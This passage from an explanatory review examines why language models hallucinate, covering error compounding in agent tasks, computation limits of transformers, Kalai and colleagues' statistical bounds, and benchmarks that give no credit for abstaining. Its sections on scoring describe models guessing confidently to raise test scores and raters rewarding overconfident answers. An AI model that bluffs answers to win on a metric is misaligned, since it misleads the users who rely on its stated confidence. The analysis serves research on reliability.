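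In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while people had about 0.37. Newer models failed less often overall, but their k hardly changed.

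METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already contained a hint of this. The 80 percent lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent lengths. The ratio would be about three with a constant failure rate, about four with k = 0.8, and between six and seven with k = 0.6.

A falling failure rate would count against the argument that errors pile up, because an agent that had already worked for an hour would be less likely to fail in the next minute than one that had just started. But the average rate can also fall when the risk on each task stays constant, because attempts at the riskier tasks tend to fail earlier. Suppose that half of the tasks carry a constant 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10 percent risk. At the start, the average risk is 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the riskier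 tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving attempts is only about 1.5 percent.

Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length, however accurate, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. He suggests looking at repeated attempts at the same task instead. In his model, the chance that two attempts at a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. If the failure rate is constant, k is 1, and two attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the two attempts are less risky than the single two-hour attempt, k is above 1, so the failure rate rises during the task.

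This method gave a rising failure rate for all five leading models in METR's first set of data. In a later set, the result depended on how METR had estimated the human working times. Zhao cautions that the method needs assumptions the data cannot confirm, and that a k above 1 might only mean that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. For now, METR's data don't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

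Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that when an agent attempted a task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent, this should have happened in only about 60 percent of cases. Some of the agreement may have a trivial cause, such as a fault that affected all the attempts METR launched together. But if the agreement is mostly real, many failures happen because the agent lacks something the task needs and would fail again with a fresh start, not because of the unlucky slips that LeCun's formula describes.

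The METR paper also contains some direct evidence that models can recover from mistakes. In transcripts of failed runs, its researchers found that newer models adapted to their mistakes markedly better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. The newer models still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

Compounding errors can still do harm. Anyone who has to get many steps right with no chance to correct them, such as a person copying out a long number, will succeed less often as the number of steps grows. Sawtell-Rickson points out that the same is true of the world models LeCun would like to build instead. These models predict how a situation will develop, and if each prediction is slightly off, the errors add up. A different design would need a lower e or a higher r to do better, and developers can also change both without giving up token-by-token generation.

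### Too little computation per token

LeCun's other argument is that a language model cannot adjust its computation to the difficulty of a question. Each token passes through the same number of layers, 36 or 92 in the examples he gave Fridman, so the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. An easy question and an impossible one get the same amount of computation if their answers are the same length. People spend more time on difficult problems, and LeCun concluded that the reasoning in language models was "very, very primitive".

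This was a fair description of chatbots that answered straight away. But by the same argument, computation grows with the number of tokens, so a model can do more of it by writing out its working first. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a one-line answer does about a thousand times as much computation as one that writes 10. Reasoning models do this, and they can write more when a problem is harder, as o1-preview did with improbable ciphers. LeCun expected systems with this ability to look extremely different from autoregressive language models, but reasoning models still generate text one token at a time. He also objected that producing many candidate texts and choosing the best is horribly inefficient. That may be true, but an inefficient method can still reach correct answers.

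Complexity theory gives a more exact account of what a model can do without written steps. A transformer's layers run one after another, each working on all the tokens at once, and the number of layers is the same for a long question as for a short one. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) cites an earlier proof that this puts transformers in a rather weak class called TC⁰, the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is, if its gates can take a majority vote. Such circuits can multiply and sort numbers, but they probably can't follow a long chain of instructions in which each step needs the result of the one before. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

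Peng and colleagues have their own proof that doesn't depend on this belief. It concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. To find a person's maternal grandfather, for example, you look up the person's mother and then her father. They prove that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably when the number of people is large enough.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same proof and describes it as a game with three players. Grace has a list of everybody's mother, Faye has a list of everybody's father, and Xavier has one person's name. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but no other communication is allowed. Grace can't tell Faye whose father to look up, so Faye has to send nearly her whole list. For 1,000 people, that takes about 10,000 bits, since each entry needs about 10. A transformer layer works like one round of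 this game, and its dimensions limit the size of the messages, so a long enough list won't fit.

The proof covers only one layer, and real models have dozens. Once one layer has found the mother, the next can look up her father. So the theorem doesn't show that a real model must fail at this question, although Peng and colleagues give examples of models failing with quite short lists. It does suggest why longer family trees are a problem. Each further generation needs another round of messages, and the model eventually runs out of layers.

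*Limits of Deep Learning* proves the same limit for single layers of state-space models, networks that read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. The limit therefore comes from passing a small amount of information in one go, and replacing the transformer with a state-space model would not remove it.

Writing out the steps removes this limit. If a model writes "The mother is Ann", the name becomes part of its input, and the model can find Ann's father with one more lookup. The same network can trace 50 generations by writing 50 lines. Sinha and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers need such written steps for sequential tasks, and their results for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 agree with it.

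But each written step is also another chance to make a mistake. A model that needs 1,000 steps and makes a permanent mistake in 0.1 percent of them will finish correctly only 37 percent of the time. With fewer steps, it might not have enough computation to solve the problem. The limits on computation therefore lead a model to write longer answers, which makes its ability to recover from errors more important.

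Peng and colleagues present their theorem as a possible root cause of hallucination, but it explains some reasoning errors much better than it explains invented facts. When a model makes up a birthday, its prompt contains no list from which it could have worked out the right one.

### Limits on any reasoner

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue more broadly in *Hallucination Stations* that language models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain level of complexity nor check that the results are correct. This would also apply to agents, including those that check other agents' work.

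An opinion piece in the Financial Express traces the argument to a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Some problems require a minimum number of computing steps, whatever the method. For example, if chess is extended to larger boards, the time needed to work out who will win from a given position must grow exponentially with the size of the board. A transformer does only a finite amount of computation for each response, so some problems will need more than it can do. According to the article, the model then hallucinates because it doesn't detect the shortfall.

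The theorem is sound, but it applies to every computer and to networks of any design, not just transformers. It should also apply to people, because a brain's speed and memory are limited. Most people can't multiply two 10-digit numbers in their heads but can on paper, which gives them more memory and time. A comparison between a model that must answer at once and a person who has an afternoon and a notepad reflects their working conditions as much as their designs.

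The last step of the argument, from a problem that is too hard to a hallucination, is the weakest. A model with too little computation can't work out the correct answer, but it doesn't have to give a wrong one, because it could say that it doesn't know. Similarly, a person who can't multiply the two numbers usually knows it, since noticing that a calculation is too long is much easier than doing it.

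Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the transformer must always continue the text and cannot defer or decline. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and nothing in the network prevents a model from producing it. They themselves mention that fine-tuning rewards complete answers and penalises refusals, which is a matter of training rather than architecture. Their best example is a question about what Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived many centuries later. They say that a model may answer as if the premise were true, although it often gives both men's dates correctly when asked. They also admit that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake.

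The Sikkas' claim about checking is right for some tasks but doesn't hold for complex tasks in general. The Financial Express compares a model that verifies its own work to a ruler that has to calibrate itself, but for some problems checking is far easier than solving. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 300-digit number can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone who has them can confirm the answer with one multiplication. For other problems, such as whether White can force a win on a very large chessboard, checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

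Engineers usually respond that a model can pass a hard calculation to ordinary software. The Financial Express replies that the model must first realise that it needs help, and that it may hallucinate before it calls the software. This is a good point about reliability, since an agent that reviews contracts might well misjudge which clauses it can handle, but it no longer has much to do with computational complexity. Recognising a long multiplication takes very little computation, and a developer can also have the software take over every calculation automatically. If a problem is too hard for the software as well, no human-level system could solve it either.

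### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models do well up to a point and then fail as a task gets longer. They concluded that these models, though they write out steps, give only an illusion of thinking. The paper set off a long public argument about what such a failure means.

Sinha and colleagues accept the result but dispute the interpretation. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In the Apple experiments, the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong. Sinha and colleagues infer that the models had the right plan but made errors in carrying it out, as in the task of adding up numbers. Khan and colleagues (2025) call the failure an "agentic gap" in their reply, but Sinha and colleagues say that they, too, mistake a problem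 of execution for one of reasoning or planning.

In some puzzles, a small chance of error at each move would produce a sudden collapse as the puzzle gets larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. Suppose that a model makes a mistake it never corrects in one move out of a thousand. It will solve the puzzle 88 percent of the time with 7 discs (127 moves), 36 percent with 10 discs (1,023 moves) and 2 percent with 12 discs (4,095 moves). On a graph, the model would appear to stop understanding the puzzle at around 10 discs, even though its ability to choose the next move never changed.

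This doesn't prove that the models in the Apple paper failed for that reason. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, so their experiment shows that execution errors alone can cause a collapse, but not that the Apple paper's models had a complete plan. Those models might have learned the opening moves of a well-known puzzle without understanding the rest.

The distinction also matters less for classifying the errors than for fixing them. A model that knows the rules and the position but still makes an illegal move has made a reasoning error, whatever the cause, because it has drawn a wrong conclusion from sufficient information. But if the cause is a slip, the model doesn't need a new architecture to avoid the error. It could write a short program that lists the moves, much as a person would if asked for all 4,095 of them.

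Mathematics is a harder test, because finding a proof takes planning as well as execution, and one false step can invalidate it. If a language model proved a difficult new theorem, that would count against the broad claim that a model built this way cannot handle complex tasks. It would not contradict the narrower result of Peng and colleagues, which concerns a single layer working without written steps. It would also fit poorly with LeCun's formula, since a proof can run to many thousands of tokens.

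Mathematicians can also have a model write a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can try again before the mistake becomes part of the proof. If the checker catches 99 percent of the errors in a process with a 1 percent risk per step, the chance of completing 500 steps correctly rises from 0.7 percent to 95 percent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* proposes to test whether real combinations of model and checker follow LeCun's curve or the curve with recovery, but has not yet reported results. Most people have no such program for their work. Someone who asks a model to review a contract, for example, has to rely on the model or another reader to notice mistakes.

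## Testing the explanation from learning and scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots invent facts such as somebody's birthday because of how they are trained and scored. Neither compounding errors nor a shortage of computation explains this kind of mistake, since the answer takes only a few tokens and needs no working out. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof about training and a less formal argument about scoring. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments.

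### From judging statements to producing them

The proof compares producing text without errors with judging whether a finished statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that would do badly at judging statements must also do badly at producing them. This helps because statisticians have studied yes-or-no classification for decades and know a good deal about when it fails.

The plausible texts that a model might produce divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Let p be the distribution that the training text comes from, and assume that it contains no errors. The base model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts in E, which is how often the model would produce an error if it wrote freely.

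For the judging task, mix valid texts drawn from p with an equal number of errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and otherwise rejects it. The share of the mixture that it gets wrong is err_iiv (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

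Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. Let A be the set of texts the judge accepts. Then δ is the gap between p̂(A), how often the model produces such texts, and p(A), how often they occur in the training distribution.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge rejects a valid text if the model gives it a probability of 1/|E| or less. If such texts make up a certain share of real language, a model with a small δ must put about the same share of its probability on texts that the judge rejects. Valid texts can receive at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

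When the model answers questions, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, and the threshold becomes 1 divided by that smallest number. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of a group of people and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right ones, and misclassifies half of the mixture. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

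The result is informative only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining makes it small. Suppose that texts above the threshold make up 70 percent of real language but only 60 percent of the model's output. Multiplying the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor slightly above one, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would lower the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the penalty changes with this factor. Training that reaches a minimum therefore brings δ to zero, provided the network is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

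A base model can avoid errors only by modeling text badly. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, and neither would one that only recited its training texts. If 20 percent of real statements are new, the reciting model gives them zero probability. Its δ is then 20 percentage points, which is enough to lower the bound to zero.

This kind of calibration concerns how often texts occur, not how likely an answer is to be right. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure imitates its training text poorly, so its δ may be large, but its confidence in its own answers can still be perfectly accurate. The theorem is therefore compatible with the idea that good calibration, in the weather forecaster's sense, helps a model abstain when it should.

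The proof doesn't depend on the model being a transformer. The distribution p̂ could come from any network, or from an enormous lookup table. Nor does the proof depend on the model writing one token at a time, because any distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues treat token-by-token writing as no more important than the fact that people speak one word at a time. However, this equivalence ignores how much computation is needed to calculate those probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the paper that began this line of work, Kalai and Vempala (2023) accept that a transformer with limited computing power might start a sentence that it can't complete truthfully.

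### Facts that appear only once

To calculate a number from the bound, we need to know how well the best possible judge could do. Kalai and Vempala estimated this for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A reader who hasn't seen the post can't work out whether the claim is true, and most made-up claims of this form would be false.

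Their estimate goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species so far, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of how often the model will encounter facts it has never seen.

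Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. The 2023 theorem covered only free text and had no place for "I don't know". The 2025 version adds questions and abstentions. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With at least 99 percent probability, any learning method then produces a base model with

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

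where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question c. For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. If N is a billion and 20 percent of the examples are birthdays that appear just once, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, and the model will be wrong at least 19 percent of the time, less δ. The theorem also describes a calibrated model that would be wrong no more than about 20 percent of the time in this example, so for arbitrary facts the bound is close to exact. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely bear out the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

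The calibrated model in the theorem remembers every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once. Its errors all concern people whose birthdays never appear there, and the number of singletons matters because it shows how many such people there are. Models may well also forget facts that appear only once, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

Cleaner data wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes the training text contains no falsehoods. Adding examples of "I don't know" wouldn't be enough either. The theorem allows any number of them, but a model that imitates its training text will give that answer only about as often as the text does.

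These results fit some hallucinations much better than others. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, and the singleton rate for capitals is practically zero. But Kalai and Vempala point out that published books and articles also often appear many times, in catalogues, reference lists and their authors' CVs. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, and that a different architecture or learning method might prevent it. The same is presumably true of court decisions that other decisions cite. If so, the theorem about singletons doesn't explain the invented cases in the New York brief or in most of the other filings in Charlotin's database.

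### Where the architecture comes in

Architecture enters the theory through the idea of a poor model. Some types of model can't represent a pattern however much data they get. Let G be the set of all judges that models of a given type could provide, and let opt(G) be the error rate of the best judge in that set. No model of that type can have a lower err_iiv than opt(G), so the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − |V|/|E| − δ

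with the ratio adjusted for questions as before.

The paper's example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. The best possible judge of this type is wrong half the time, and a version of the theorem for multiple-choice questions then gives an error rate of at least one half. This error is an artifact of the architecture in the strict sense, because more data wouldn't change it but a model that can look further back can avoid it.

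Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category because tokens represent letters poorly. This agrees with the evidence on input format, though that evidence didn't show that the transformer itself was at fault.

The 2026 version suggests that invented references may also belong here. A neural network stores titles in the same internal numbers as everything else it has learned, which makes it less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training text. Marcus's proposal to store facts separately is meant to fix this problem. It might help a good deal with references, because the correct titles are in the data, but it can't supply a birthday that the data never contained.

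However, the explanation from poor models is less secure than the one from singletons. Kalai and colleagues have not measured opt(G) for any modern transformer, so they show how a poor architecture would cause errors but not how many it does cause. A model may also invent a court case because a lawyer has asked for a precedent on an unusual point where none exists, and the only good answer would be to say so.

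Their list includes two other causes that affect any design. Internet text repeats common falsehoods, and a model that fits it will reproduce them. Some requests are also too hard for any computer, such as decoding a securely encrypted message without the key. Under the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid answer to such a request.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

All of these bounds concern base models. A developer could in principle use post-training to teach the model to decline whenever it is unsure, which is why Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their second argument is about why developers haven't done this training more thoroughly.

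Most tests give points only for right answers, so a guess with probability q of being right scores q points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Guessing also raises the average score of a model with a search engine, since the search will sometimes find nothing.

The researchers checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. On SWE-bench, a model that submits a broken repair scores the same as one that admits it couldn't find the fault. The exception, WildBench, uses other language models to score conversations from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user, which would seem to include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair answer that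 may contain hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to subtract points for mistakes and to tell the model how many. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, which doesn't fit its own formula, and the *Nature* version has 3.) An answer with probability q of being right is then worth

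q − 3 × (1 − q) = 4q − 3

points on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.75. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9.

A test can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident. Penalizing mistakes is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues' own proposal is to state the scoring rule in each question, in the main tests as well as in special tests of hallucination. If the rule is hidden, a cautious model will score better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so nobody can say which is better. If the question states the rule,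 the same model can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### How often models guess

Ranking models by accuracy penalizes abstaining. Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly, and left 2.6 percent unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and left 63.2 percent unanswered. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

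The researchers then told both models that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question, and its accuracy rose by 6 points to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2. It had answered an additional 62 percent or so of the questions, but only roughly one in ten of those extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of its answers when it was free to decline. It had therefore declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. But even when free to decline, it gave more wrong answers than right ones, so with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer it would have scored higher by declining every question.

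In February 2026, the researchers ran a larger experiment on four leading models. They had each model answer every question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The method works because guesses tend to vary. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record an example in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. When asked what PGGB stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 produced both "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

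| Model | Right answers | Right answers with the check | Right minus wrong | Right minus wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones for every 100 questions. A developer who cared only about accuracy would still have turned the check off for GPT-5 and the other three models.

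Stating a penalty of 1 point in the question also raised scores without any check, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. So some of the wrong answers were guesses that the models could have withheld, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to prevent them. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough.

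Kalai and colleagues also report that, with the marking rule stated, the check improved scores at every penalty above zero. They report an improvement at zero too, but there they replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers, because abstaining has no benefit without a penalty.

These models are no longer the strongest. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a newer test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the test as 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all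 the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57 percent, but a net score of only 20, according to Artificial Analysis, so it must have answered about 37 percent of the questions wrongly. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86 percent of the time instead of declining. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-6 Astra, first with a net score of 44. Astra was not among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most about 21 percent wrong.

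Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong and left about 10 percent without a full answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

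Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. GPT-5 did better when the question stated the penalty, and Fable 5.1 might too, so the calculation shows only how its current answers would score.

A low hallucination rate means little unless the model's accuracy is also known. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate in the October version, at 4 percent. But its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question.

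### Objections to the account

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the idea isn't new. That is true of the part about scoring, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper on error penalties. The link between judging and producing text appears to be new, but the age of the idea doesn't affect whether it is right.

A more serious problem is that the second half of the account has much weaker support than the first, which is a theorem. The second half assumes that rewarding guesses in tests leads developers to produce models that guess. This is plausible, since developers use test scores to choose between data sets, training methods and finished models. But in its summary of the work, OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The experiments with stated penalties changed the prompt, not the training.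 A proper test would involve training the same base model twice, once with right-or-wrong marking and once with penalties, and comparing how often the two versions guessed.

Human feedback, like tests, can reward confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, so the training teaches the model to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats human feedback as a separate source of hallucination, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. If this is right, fixing the leaderboards would leave some of the pressure to sound sure. This doesn't help settle the dispute about architecture, though, since people could reward any kind of system for sounding sure.

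The theorem about singletons also treats facts as completely arbitrary, which real facts seldom are. A person's name, for instance, is a clue to where they were born, and a model that uses such clues will be right more often than the theorem allows. However, the theorem also assumes perfect training data and one fixed way of stating each fact, and dropping either assumption would probably raise the error rate. The 20 percent figure for birthdays is an illustration, and Kalai and colleagues don't report a singleton rate for the training data of any commercial model.

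Finally, ordinary users don't state a confidence target, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the usual tests are closer to real requests in this respect. The harm from a wrong answer also varies between requests. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. A model that does well when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer might still misjudge that penalty when the prompt leaves it out. Kalai and colleagues' scheme also has only three outcomes, and a person who isn't sure often says something in between, such as "sometime in autumn, I think".

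### Whether developers can train abstention

Training can produce sensible abstention only if the model has some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and others in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA also suggest that models have such a sign.

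Post-training can also damage this ability. In a multiple-choice test in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, which suggests that a model that hallucinates less should predict text less faithfully. They add that the test measured a different kind of calibration from theirs, so it is weak support. The result could equally mean that the training had made GPT-4 overconfident.

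How developers teach models new facts also seems to matter. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which Gekhman and others further trained models on information that was new to the models. Hallucinations became rarer at first and then more common as training went on.

The largest effects appear in comparisons between commercial models, but these aren't controlled experiments. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 77 percent with o4-mini to 21 percent with GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI's models improved again between GPT-5.5 and Astra. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this came from rewarding abstention rather than from other changes. The comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini is more informative because the two models were almost equally accurate when both had to guess. Greater knowledge therefore can't explain the difference in wrong answers, which must come from how readily each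 model declined to answer.

The incentives have also begun to change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from version 4.0 of its main index, including the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, and added others, including AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic uses the same net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. With a penalty of 1 point, answering at 51 percent confidence still raises the expected score, but that confidence is far too low for a legal citation.

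### What a different design would inherit

A new kind of network that learned to match the same text would face the same lower bound for arbitrary facts, since the bound holds for any p̂ with a small δ. It might do better on references and letter counts, where a poor representation may cause the errors. Critics of the transformer could therefore be right about these errors.

Some proposed designs wouldn't learn by matching text. The theorem doesn't constrain their error rate, because their δ could be large. But the judge's failure on unseen birthdays isn't specific to language models. If the answer is random and absent from the data, no learner can work it out by reasoning. A human-level system could look up the date, and a good search tool would make such gaps much rarer. Some dates, though, aren't recorded anywhere it could search, and for those it can only guess or decline to answer.

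Whether the new system guesses or declines when it lacks a fact will depend on what its training rewarded. If developers select it by counting right answers, a system that guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't, just as o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini. A system scored differently has no such reason to guess. By declining, it loses some answers that would have been right, about 6 in every 100 for GPT-5-mini, but it doesn't have to state a falsehood merely because it lacks a fact. To avoid mistakes about what it claims to know, it also needs accurate confidence, which the four models tested in February 2026 didn't have when they lost 3 points for a mistake.

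## Reading the impossibility theorems

Under the statistical bound of Kalai and colleagues, a system can still avoid hallucination by looking up a fact it lacks or declining to answer. Other theorems seem to show that hallucination is unavoidable. They apply to any computer program, whatever its architecture, training data or scoring, so they would also apply to a human-level system that runs on a computer.

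The oldest result of this kind dates from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A chatbot that always answers such questions must therefore get some of them wrong. Bastounis and colleagues call this a trivial consequence of Turing's work, and what the newer theorems add depends on their exact assumptions.

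### A truth chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any text as input and always returns text. (Xu's paper on the open world is a different paper with a similar title.) They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. In training, the model receives as many inputs as its developers like, each with its correct output. It hallucinates if, however long the training lasts, its output still differs from f's on at least one input.

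The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues start with any collection of models that a program could list one by one. Such a collection can include every language model now in use, with each stage of a model's training counted as a separate model. They number the models and all possible questions, then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they choose an answer to question 100 that differs from the answers of all the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question. Model 7 is then wrong about question 7 and every question after it.

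The proof does not depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time. It also covers a group of models that vote on an answer and a model that checks its own work, since each of these is also a program.

The proof starts with a list of models and then defines a truth that contradicts each of them. This truth is computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly, although that program would fail on a different truth. The theorem therefore shows that no program can learn every possible truth, but not that every program must fail on the truth of our world. Facts such as people's birthdays weren't chosen to contradict a model's answers.

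Xu and colleagues also give more practical examples, such as listing every string of n letters made up of a's and b's. With n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion strings, far too many for a model to write out in one answer. Even an answer admitting this limit counts as a hallucination under the formal definition, because only the full list matches f.

They are more lenient in their discussion, where they accept that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They exclude models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a search engine. They also state that the theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute. It therefore doesn't cover the most familiar hallucinations, such as invented birthdays.

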